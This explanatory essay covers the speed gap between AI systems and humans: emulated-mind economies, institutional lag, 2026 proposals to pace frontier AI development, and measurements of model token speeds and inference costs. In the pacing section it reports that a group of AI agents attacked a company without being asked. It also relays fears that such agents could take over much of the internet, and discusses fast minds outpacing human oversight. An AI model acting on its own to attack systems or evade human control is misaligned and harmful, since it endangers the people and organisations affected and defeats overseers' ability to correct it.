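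Simulation removes the wait when people know the rules and can apply them with little computation, as in chess or much of circuit design. It is least useful when the missing information is in other people's heads. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that no simulator can supply the reactions of customers or voters, because these do not exist until people encounter the product or candidate. He compares a mind that improves itself in isolation to himself preparing for a twelve-hour board game. He has weeks to work out a strategy, and it is usually useless within five minutes of play. Reed admits that parts of his case are speculative. A good model of human behaviour might predict some of these reactions, but it would need checking against real people, which can only happen at the speed they respond.

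The remaining option is to leave people out. This works best for tasks done entirely on a computer, and for an owner who controls the whole process. It works badly when the goal is someone's consent, business or vote. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect the law, so his list applies less to one that would not. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hold that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI system, so some delays are a matter of policy. Suppose that, of the three months of waiting in the 12-month project, one is for official approval and two are for cell cultures. At s = 50, a party that ignored the approval would finish in 2.2 months instead of 3.2, and would still spend nearly all of that time waiting for the cells.

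## Managing the speed gap through law, trade or slower machines

Many writers accept that the outside world delays a fast mind but still expect machines to become much faster than people. They disagree about how people should respond. The economist Robin Hanson thinks slow humans could live alongside much faster minds if everyone traded under the same laws. Others see human institutions as the weak point, because courts and parliaments do not decide any faster when the machines around them speed up. In 2026, some people who build AI began asking for ways to slow its development.

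### Buying speed

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy in which emulated minds do nearly all the work. Each has the skills and motives of the person it was copied from, but can run at almost any speed its owner will pay for.

Hanson expects the cost of running such a mind to rise in proportion to its speed, probably over a range from a millionth to a million times human speed. This is plausible because a brain does a huge number of small things at once. An owner can double the speed by spreading the same neurons over twice as many processors, or halve it by having two minds take turns on the same processors.

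If a mind's hourly cost is proportional to its speed, a given amount of thinking costs the same at any speed. Suppose a mind costs $1 an hour at human speed. A job that needs 2,000 hours of thinking, about a working year, then costs $2,000. At s = 1,000, the mind costs $1,000 an hour but finishes in two hours, so the job still costs $2,000. Employers could therefore pick a speed to suit each job without paying more for faster work, provided that the hardware is available.

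Very slow minds cost more per thought. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, which looks at how slow the slowest emulated minds would run, notes that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Suppose that at human speed the computing costs 99 cents an hour and the memory one cent. At a hundredth of human speed, the computing costs about one cent and the memory still costs one. The owner then pays about two cents an hour for a hundredth of the thinking, which is about double the price per thought. Slowing the mind further saves at most another cent an hour.

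Nobody has emulated a human brain, so all of this is inference from how brains and computers work. Hanson also expects the height of the body a mind can naturally control to shrink in proportion to the mind's speed, to about two millimetres at s = 1,000.

### A boss at 21 times human speed

One of Hanson's examples is a firm with 256 workers in teams of four. An ordinary hierarchy would need 64 team leaders, 16 managers above them, four directors and a chief executive. Hanson keeps the workers and team leaders at human speed but replaces the 21 people above them with a single boss who runs at 21 times human speed (s = 21). This boss costs as much as 21 minds at human speed, so the firm pays no more. One person then knows what every team is doing, and news no longer passes through two layers of managers who each leave something out.

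In an eight-hour day, the boss has 168 subjective hours, or more than two and a half hours for each team leader. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that the leaders might speed up to the boss's pace for their meetings. A meeting of one subjective hour at s = 21 would take a leader away from the team for less than three minutes.

An online critic of the scheme asked why only the boss should be fast. Sixteen workers, four team leaders and a chief executive, all at s = 16, could do as much work as the 256 workers, and the firm would have 21 minds to coordinate instead of 321. The critic seems to be right about work that is entirely thinking. A fast boss with slow workers makes more sense when something else sets the workers' pace, such as a machine or a human customer.

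### Speed as social class

Hanson expects speed to become a mark of rank. Fast minds would tend to be the bosses, hear news first and set the fashions. They would also embody more wealth, because their hardware costs more, while poor minds would often have to run slowly. When two minds of different speeds met, the slower one would be easier to read, because the faster one would have time to consider each expression before showing it and to study the other's. Hanson thinks bosses might hide their feelings while expecting subordinates to reveal theirs, perhaps by giving direct access to their hardware. He concludes that such a society would be even more unequal than he had supposed from differences in wealth and lifespan alone.

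Sandberg adds that the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation. Fast systems therefore have a reason to deal mainly with one another, even if they are not hostile to people.

### Why slow humans might keep their property

Humans would be at the bottom of this order, at s = 1, and couldn't earn a living by working. Employers could copy good workers, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a mind, which would be far too little to feed a person. Hanson expects humans to live on what they own instead. They would start out with most of the land, shares and buildings, and he thinks the new economy might double in size every month or so. An investment that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. People who owned nothing would depend on charity, relatives or insurance they had bought in time.

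This arrangement works only if the fast minds leave human property alone. Hanson compares humans with today's pensioners, who own a great deal and would be easy to rob. He thinks workers don't rob them largely because both groups rely on shared institutions. The same courts, banks and contracts protect everyone's savings, so an attack on one group's property would make the rest worry about their own. He argues that emulated minds who relied on the same legal and financial systems as humans would have a similar reason not to take human property.

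The main objection to relying on shared law to protect humans is that fast minds may stop needing it. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once the settlers were strong enough. If emulated minds could enforce contracts among themselves, they might take human property without endangering their own.

Hanson's answer depends on how closely the two groups' affairs are connected. The settlers could break a treaty without casting doubt on their own title deeds, because a treaty joins two separate legal systems. If humans and emulated minds own shares in the same firms and use the same courts, cancelling one group's claims while leaving the rest intact is harder. The fast minds might also want the law to protect slow owners because they expect to retire to slower, cheaper speeds themselves. Hanson adds that the era might last only a year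 or two by the calendar, so humans would not need the protection for long.

The speed gap is a problem for this answer. A lawsuit that takes six months lasts 500 subjective years at s = 1,000, and no business could wait that long for a verdict. Fast minds would need their own courts for almost every dispute, and these courts could then develop without human judges or legislators. A legal bargain would also have to survive 2,000 subjective years to last two calendar years. Hanson himself expects fast minds to coordinate with one another more easily in a contest with slower ones. They could agree on a change to the law and put it into effect over a weekend. His argument gives humans good reason to keep their property and courts tied to those of the machines, but it doesn't show that humans would succeed.

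### Machines, controllers and deliberation

Sandberg's analysis starts from human institutions and does not depend on emulated minds. He distinguishes two gaps that widen as computers speed up: a *cybernetic gap* between a process and whoever is supposed to control it, and an *ethical gap* between the process and the people who must decide what it should be for.

The cybernetic gap matters because late corrections can do harm. Suppose a tank is one degree too warm, and every hour a controller changes its temperature by the full error on the latest reading. If the reading is current, one correction fixes the problem. If it is an hour old, the controller keeps cooling the tank after it has reached the right temperature, then warms it too much, and the temperature swings between one degree below the target and one degree above it forever. If the reading is two hours old, the swings grow. Smaller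 corrections can restore stability, but the controller then takes longer to deal with a real fault.

Sandberg says that slow reactions cause the same problem for a helmsman whose boat sways and for an empire whose army reaches a rebellious province after it has dug in. Rulers gave the governors of distant provinces the power to act quickly. This helps with a rebellion, but the governors can also use that power to rebel.

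Sandberg uses nuclear missiles to show how little time there can be for deliberation. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which may leave time for a telephone call. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes five minutes, which leaves very little time to discuss whether a launch was an accident. Drone pilots face a milder form of this problem. As their equipment gets faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part and lowers its performance, but still needs time to judge whether to fire.

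Faster technology can narrow the cybernetic gap, since a computer can watch another computer. The ethical gap is harder to close that way. A computer can process a routine permit application in seconds, but people still need time to understand a new situation and argue about what they want. Sandberg expects more and more situations in which somebody has to act without a policy. He also warns that governments may come to favour whatever they can automate over slower procedures that require judgement, and that the public may not accept the results as legitimate.

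Amodei makes a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard needs a whole day to greet another tree, and two hobbits struggle to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. Sandberg notices something the comparison leaves out: fast computers also strengthen governments. A state that can search for a person in real time has a power it lacked when the search took weeks of paperwork.

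### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe what the gap might look like for a whole society. They ask readers to imagine all the scientific and technological developments they would expect by 2125, at the pace of the last hundred years, arriving within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this likely even on conservative assumptions.

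MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on the amount of research labour. In Forethought's summary of the paper, they say that the cognitive labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold every year. At that rate, AI systems that matched the total effort of human researchers one year would supply 400 times as much two years later. They maintain that once AI could meaningfully stand in for human researchers, the compressed century would follow even if AI systems did not improve themselves, developers stopped adding computing power and gains in efficiency slowed. The amount of progress would still depend on laboratories, factories and the other bottlenecks.

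Applying the same compression to the past gives an idea of the difficulty for institutions:

| Period | Actual length | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from its start to the first bomb test | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| First bomb test to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |

If AI researchers made technology advance ten times as fast, a president would face forty years' worth of new technology in a four-year term. Kennedy and his advisers spent the first week of the missile crisis debating whether to bomb Cuba. If the 13-day crisis had been compressed into 31 hours, they would have had to decide within the first day. People would have just as little time if the speedup came from having many AI researchers rather than fast ones.

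MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse, including what to do about new weapons of mass destruction, how to stop someone from using AI to set up a dictatorship, who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. Governments could ask AI systems for advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse would welcome better collective decision-making. But they don't think people can leave everything to later, wiser machines, because some of the decisions will come before such machines exist. They therefore recommend preparing in advance. Sandberg similarly observes that when there is no time for careful thought, people can still carry out plans they made earlier.

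### The calls to slow down

People can also try to gain time by slowing the machines' development. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of AI development (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

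According to The Decoder, the statement asks for the ability to slow AI development, and its signatories disagree among themselves. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably helped it attract so many signatories, since people who never expect to need a slowdown can still want the option. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, saying in a statement quoted by thezvi that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to control its pace.

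Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, every company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Promises to slow down are then worthless unless someone enforces them. The companies may instead be in a different game, in which each would gladly slow down if it could be sure that the rest were doing so. In that case, reliable inspections might be enough. The companies' public statements are weak evidence of which game they are playing, because a company that intended to race would have reason to sound willing to slow down.

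In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to work together, and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the fullest case for slowing down, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

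He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time. The companies would then be filling Sandberg's policy vacuum themselves.

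Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that worry him now. Studying them would not have taught researchers much about later systems. Today's models do show these faults, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. It would also give the public more time to debate how to use the technology.

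Sandberg provides a way to weigh such a delay. Some risks, such as nuclear war, build up with every year the world stays in a dangerous situation. Others come from a single transition and fall when people have longer to prepare. If the first kind amounted to 0.1 per cent a year and powerful AI could remove it, a two-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk. On this measure alone, the delay would be worthwhile if the preparation reduced the risk from the transition by more than that. A full accounting would also include deaths from diseases that AI might have cured sooner.

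### Those who refused

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". By the same account, China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep control in Washington.

The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while supporting restrictions on the advanced chips it can buy. He considers the restrictions necessary because an authoritarian state might otherwise take the lead while others were being careful. But an offer to slow down together looks less generous to China when it comes from a country that intends to stay ahead.

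Trump's objection is strongest if a short lead is enough to win and the other side will not slow down. Amodei replies that democratic countries have room for some caution because they are ahead, and that the chip restrictions help keep them ahead. How much room they have depends on the size of the lead, which he reportedly puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a rule delayed American companies by 60 to 90 days with each new generation of models, the delays would add up to 8 to 12 months over four generations. The lead would shrink by less than that because other work would continue during each delay, but a country that slowed down alone could not do so indefinitely.

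### What a waiting period would do

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the other principles as compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing.

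A waiting period deliberately limits the pace of development. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model and each model halves the time needed for the next. The table shows how a compulsory wait after each model would change the first ten generations.

| Wait after each model | Time until the tenth model can work on the eleventh | Gap between the ninth and tenth models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 9 hours |
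| 14 days | 17 months | 14 days |
| 60 days | 32 months | 60 days |
| 90 days | 42 months | 90 days |

The halving is an invented figure, and progress might not speed up so regularly. But the example shows why the rule slows development only slightly at first and a great deal later. A 14-day wait adds little to six months of work. Once a model takes only hours to build, the wait accounts for nearly all the time, and people still have two weeks to examine each model before it helps to make another. The protection would be weaker if a company could make rapid progress with its older models while it waited, or if it split one large advance into several small ones that each fell below the legal threshold.

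Anthropic adopted the 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and he said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

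The speed-up that worried him was already measurable. According to The Straits Times, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* adds that six METR researchers had been working inside the company since mid-October. This near-doubling is far smaller than the speed-up in the table's runaway process, in which the tenth model arrives about 500 times as fast as the first.

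### Too much, too little or the wrong limit

Some critics thought the November plan gave officials too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objects that Amodei talks at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for the largest developers to suit those developers, who can pay for lawyers and would help write the rules. The first objection applies to any regulator with real authority. The second is less convincing for a waiting period, which burdens the leading companies most and hardly affects a small firm that never trains a frontier model.

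Others found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and outside evaluators already have less access than the companies promised. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but much of his argument concerns authoritarian states that would carry on, and that reason would no longer apply if they stopped too.

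According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of passing a law, but Trump could veto it.

OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still supervise what the models do. Altman and Brockman say that a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and that OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position. They don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

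Publishing each company's progress could make companies less careful about safety. Sandberg cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build powerful AI and safety work slows each of them down. The teams tend to neglect safety, and knowing each other's progress makes this worse, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Sharing information about progress is therefore safer alongside an enforceable agreement.

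OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not measure speed, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and run the same model ten times as fast. Amodei's waiting period has a similar gap, because it delays a new model's work on its successors but does not slow the model's thinking about anything else.

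## How much faster AI systems think today

A rule limiting the speed of AI systems would need a way to measure that speed, and the obvious measures give very different results. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced text about 20 times as fast as a person speaks. The same system would be about ten million times faster than a brain if judged by the clock rate of its chips. But voice assistants in 2025 took longer to reply than a friend would.

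### From clock cycles to tokens

In 2024 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* why a chip does so little thinking in each clock cycle. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the model's layers. A typical large model had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications, so one token needed about 200 multiplications that had to be done in sequence.

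Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip at the time, runs at about 1.4 billion cycles per second. It needs about 30 cycles just to fetch a number from its nearest memory cache, and 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, to do any matrix multiplication at all. A multiplication big enough to keep the chip busy takes at least 100 microseconds. One token therefore takes

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

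which allows 50 tokens per second. The chip's clock ticks 28 million times for each of them.

During those 20 milliseconds, the chip can work on many requests. If it handles 100 at once, it produces 5,000 tokens per second in total, but each user still gets only 50, because the model cannot finish a token until it has the previous one.

Erdil went further and denied that the models of the time thought faster than people in any meaningful sense. By one estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second. A leading model used between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so at 50 tokens per second it did at most 5 per cent as much computation as a brain.

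Commenters objected to this last step because the brain estimate describes internal processing, and some other process might reach the same conclusions with far less arithmetic. One commenter preferred to compare output. At fifty tokens per second, a model writes about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 an hour, which is easily 100 times what a programmer usually writes. Erdil agreed that models produce text faster, by his estimate about 20 times as fast as a person types, but replied that quality also matters, since a computer can produce random tokens very quickly. GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5 but was the better choice for difficult tasks.

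Another suggestion was to compare only tasks that both sides can do. On those, one commenter put language models 10 to 100 times ahead. Even then, machines don't always win on speed. According to Erdil, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could play as well as the top humans, but only with vastly more time per move. (Another commenter doubted this, because the computers had little memory and could not make good use of the extra time.)

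Measuring subjective time requires matched tasks of this kind. Tokens are easier to count, though, and most published figures use them.

### Twenty times as fast as speech

A person who speaks at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words per second, or about 3.3 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token. Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* gives the normal speed of Claude Opus 4.6 as 65 tokens per second, about 20 times as fast as the speaker. The table extends the comparison to other systems.

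| System in 2026 | Tokens per second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 | 20 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in fast mode | 170 | 51 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 360 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 to 80 | 16 to 24 times |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | 45 to 54 | 14 to 16 times |

Fast mode, which costs extra, reaches the fifty-fold speed that some scenarios of rapid AI research assume, though only on this measure.

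The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and the Taalas chip come from the programmer Willison (2026), who quotes an OpenAI employee for the former. Spark and the model on the Taalas chip are both weaker than the leading models. Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Goedecke found that it got confused and made mistakes with its tools that the full model never would. The start-up Taalas built its chip for a small model from 2024. Fast models aren't always weak, however. In October 2025, the software company Windsurf released one that ran at up to 950 tokens per second and, according to the company, performed nearly as well as the best coding models.

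The last two rows cover models from the second half of the year. For Claude Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported 52.8 tokens per second around its launch, and *Claude Opus 5の知能、性能、料金の分析*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, later reported 80. For GPT-6 Astra, two Artificial Analysis pages report 54 and 45. Speeds change with demand and the provider's hardware, so small differences mean little. The leading models of late 2026 produced tokens at roughly the rate Erdil had calculated in 2024, although they could do much more with them.

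The ratio also changes if the model is compared with human reading or typing instead of speech. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts human reading speed at about 10 tokens per second, and Claude Opus 4.6 was only 6.5 times as fast as that. It was nearly 50 times as fast as a person typing one word per second. Speech, reading and typing speeds don't measure the speed of silent thought, which nobody can count in tokens.

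### Reasoning that the user does not see

Most leading models now reason before they answer, writing out intermediate steps that take tokens and time and that the user may never see. Users can usually choose how much effort a model puts in. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results at five effort levels on the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in knowledge work, coding and science.

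| Effort | Score | Wait before the answer begins | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes |
| Medium | 52 | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes |
| High | 55 | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes |
| Extra high | 55 | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes |
| Maximum | 57 | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes |

The wait before a model starts its answer can make it slower than a person speaking. A person can say a 150-word answer, which is 200 tokens, in a minute. At low effort, the model waits 3 seconds and writes for 4, so it is about eight times as fast as the person. At maximum effort, it waits 200 seconds and writes for about 4, so it takes more than three times as long as the person. If it reasons at 45 tokens per second throughout that wait, it produces 9,000 hidden tokens, and the visible answer is about 2 per cent of the total.

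This comparison is fair only if the person already knows the answer. Someone who had to think for ten minutes before speaking would need 11 minutes in total, and the model would again be about three times as fast. Either way, the model's speed advantage is far below the factor of 14 that its token speed suggests.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use per task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same on the index, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both ran at 50 tokens per second, Astra would spend 9 minutes producing its tokens and Fable would spend 26. A developer can therefore make a model finish work much faster without raising its token speed.

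### Timing whole tasks

Timing the whole task avoids these difficulties, provided that the results are equally good. The ratio is then

human time ÷ machine time

At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task on the index. That is about 6 times as fast as a person who would take two hours, and 25 times as fast as one who would take an eight-hour working day.

Longer jobs involve many turns, in which the model acts, looks at the result and decides what to do next. One of Artificial Analysis' tests uses projects that would last several weeks, with thousands of files and many linked tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 36 minutes per task at maximum effort, while the older Opus 4.8 averaged 24 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The newer model's turns were slightly quicker, at 21 seconds against 26, but it took 103 of them instead of 55.

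A newer model can also be both faster and more successful than its predecessor. OpenAI estimated from simulations that its GPT-6 Astra model needs about 40 minutes for a task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 75 for the previous model. OpenAI also reported that the success rate rose from 65.7 to 72.6 per cent.

A machine's speed advantage is larger in calendar time than in working time. A model that is ten times as fast as an employee finishes a 40-hour week's work in four hours. Because it also works through evenings and weekends, it can do 42 weeks of the employee's work in one calendar week.

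Extra mistakes can cancel out the time a faster model saves. Goedecke thinks that using an AI agent mostly means handling its mistakes, and that a sixfold increase in speed is therefore not worth a 20 per cent increase in mistakes. For example, if a model spends six minutes on each of ten tasks and makes five mistakes that each take the user an hour to fix, the work takes six hours in total. A model six times as fast finishes all ten tasks in ten minutes, but if it makes six mistakes, the total rises to six hours and ten minutes.

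### Fifty workflows at once

The speed of a large AI project is easy to misread because it often reflects many copies working at once as well as how fast each one works. AI agents took 11 days to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. (Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system.) The port covered 535,496 lines, and about 50 workflows ran in parallel.

That comes to 48,700 lines a day in total, but only about 970 for each workflow, or 41 an hour. At ten tokens per line, a model that produces 65 tokens per second can write 41 lines in about six seconds, so the time needed to write out the code clearly did not set the pace. Agents on such a project also have to read the old code, reason about it, run tests, correct errors and wait for one another.

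A comparison with an imaginary programmer separates the sources of the speed. If she ported 200 lines in each eight-hour day and worked five days a week, she would need just over ten years, about 340 times as long as the agents. That advantage has three parts:

50 workflows × 4.2 times the working hours × 1.6 times the pace = about 340

Only the factor of 1.6 measures how much faster one workflow worked per hour. It assumes 200 lines a day, and at 100 lines a day it would be 3.2. The factor of 50 is entirely the throughput gained by having different workflows rewrite different parts of the program at the same time.

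### What speed costs

A company can serve the same model faster by using its hardware less efficiently. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. One reading can serve many users, so providers process requests in batches. Larger batches cost less per token, but the chips then have more results to send one another, which eventually slows the responses for every user.

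Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out how far more hardware can help. With N chips, each chip reads only part of the model. But the chips have to combine their results four times in every layer, and that takes longer when more of them take part. In the simplest version of his model,

time per token = reading time on one chip ÷ N + exchange time × (√N − 1)

For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the reading time is about 42 milliseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip and the exchange time is 0.64 milliseconds.

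| Chips | Reading | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 milliseconds | 0.6 milliseconds | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 milliseconds | 5.8 milliseconds | 162 |

Speed peaks at about 26 chips, and adding more makes the model slower. For GPT-4, whose design Erdil took from an outside report, the same calculation gives a maximum of 56 tokens per second, with 173 chips.

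As a rule of thumb, a model's speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Erdil also found that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by about 25 per cent at the same cost per token. Developers can use better chips to run larger models instead of faster ones, which may help explain why leading models have not become much faster.

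*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass, keeping those it accepts. If the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The output is exactly as good as the large model's own, and Erdil estimates that the method can double the speed at the same cost.

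Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic charged six times its normal price per token for the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran 2.5 times as fast, so an hour of continuous output cost 15 times as much. In Hanson's economy of emulated minds, by contrast, a given amount of thinking costs the same at any speed.

Anthropic has not explained how fast mode works. Goedecke suspects it uses smaller batches, while one of his readers suggested more aggressive speculative decoding. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the price of fast mode to twice the normal price, so the original price probably covered more than the unavoidable cost of running the model faster.

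Customers seem to value speed highly. To reproduce the speeds that providers offered, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much.

### How much faster models could run

Different hardware can avoid some of these limits. Cerebras makes chips 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so the weights travel a shorter distance. OpenAI runs Spark on these chips. Cerebras has also used them to run a large model, with about 355 billion weights, at 1,000 tokens per second.

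*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, published in 2025 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts from a Cerebras demonstration in which a model with 70 billion weights ran at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to go faster. A programming language designed for AI would need fewer tokens per program, and while waiting for a user, a model could prepare replies to the most likely answers. Developers could also train a model to reason in fewer steps, store its weights less precisely, or merge its layers so that fewer calculations have to run one after another. The proposed hardware changes include higher clock speeds with better cooling, chips with a model's weights built into the circuits, and computing with light.

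Gwern guesses that all ten methods together might cut the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, a further 150-fold gain. But the savings may overlap, because a model that has already learned to reason in a few steps has few left to remove. Several of the methods risk making the answers worse, and Gwern suggests running ten copies and choosing the best result to recover some quality. He doubts that anyone will ever need a complicated program within milliseconds, and offers the estimate mainly as evidence that human speed is not a natural limit.

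Parts of the list have since been built. The Taalas chip is custom-built for a single model. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, drafts a whole passage and refines it over several steps, rather than producing text strictly one token at a time. Willison got 2,409 tokens from it in 4.4 seconds, or more than 500 per second. Neither example uses a leading model, so they show that very fast text generation is possible, but not that the most capable systems can match it.

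### Conversation and movement

In live conversation, the delay before an AI's first word matters more than its words per second, even if it can write 20 times as fast as a person speaks. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a developer at the robotics company 1X, puts that delay at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds for the voice assistants of 2025. People in conversation react to each other every 100 to 200 milliseconds by nodding, hesitating or noticing when someone wants to interrupt, while a slower assistant has to take turns as if on a bad telephone line.

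The same delay is worse for a robot. People decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second. A model that needs 500 milliseconds to respond can make only two such decisions a second. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres between its decisions, compared with 14 centimetres if it decided as often as a person.

Electronics are fast enough for quick reactions. Gwern points out that a battery-powered virtual-reality headset tracks its wearer's movements and draws a new picture every 10 milliseconds. The difficulty is combining quick reactions with careful thought and a long memory. According to *Ultra Instinct*, some models were good at each of these, but no single model was good at all three.

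A slow model can partly avoid the problem by preparing in advance. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises a task five times, then faces ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. Such code could react far faster than the model that wrote it, as long as nothing happens that the model didn't foresee.

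### A mind without a clock

A fast mind can make full use of its speed only if it knows how much time it has. A language model has no built-in measure of elapsed time, because it works from text. A thousand tokens is the same text whether it took 15 seconds to produce, at 65 tokens per second, or less than one second, at 1,200. Similarly, Hutter's virtual people could not tell from inside their simulation that the computer had sped up. A model also cannot detect whether a user's next message arrived after a minute or a month, unless the message contains some clue.

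A model can estimate elapsed time by counting tokens only if it has an accurate figure for its own speed. A model that runs at 170 tokens per second but uses a figure of 65 would estimate that ten minutes had passed when less than four had. The count would also leave out time spent waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply. Developers can add the time to each message or let the model consult a clock, but the model still has to check the time at the right moments and adjust its plans.

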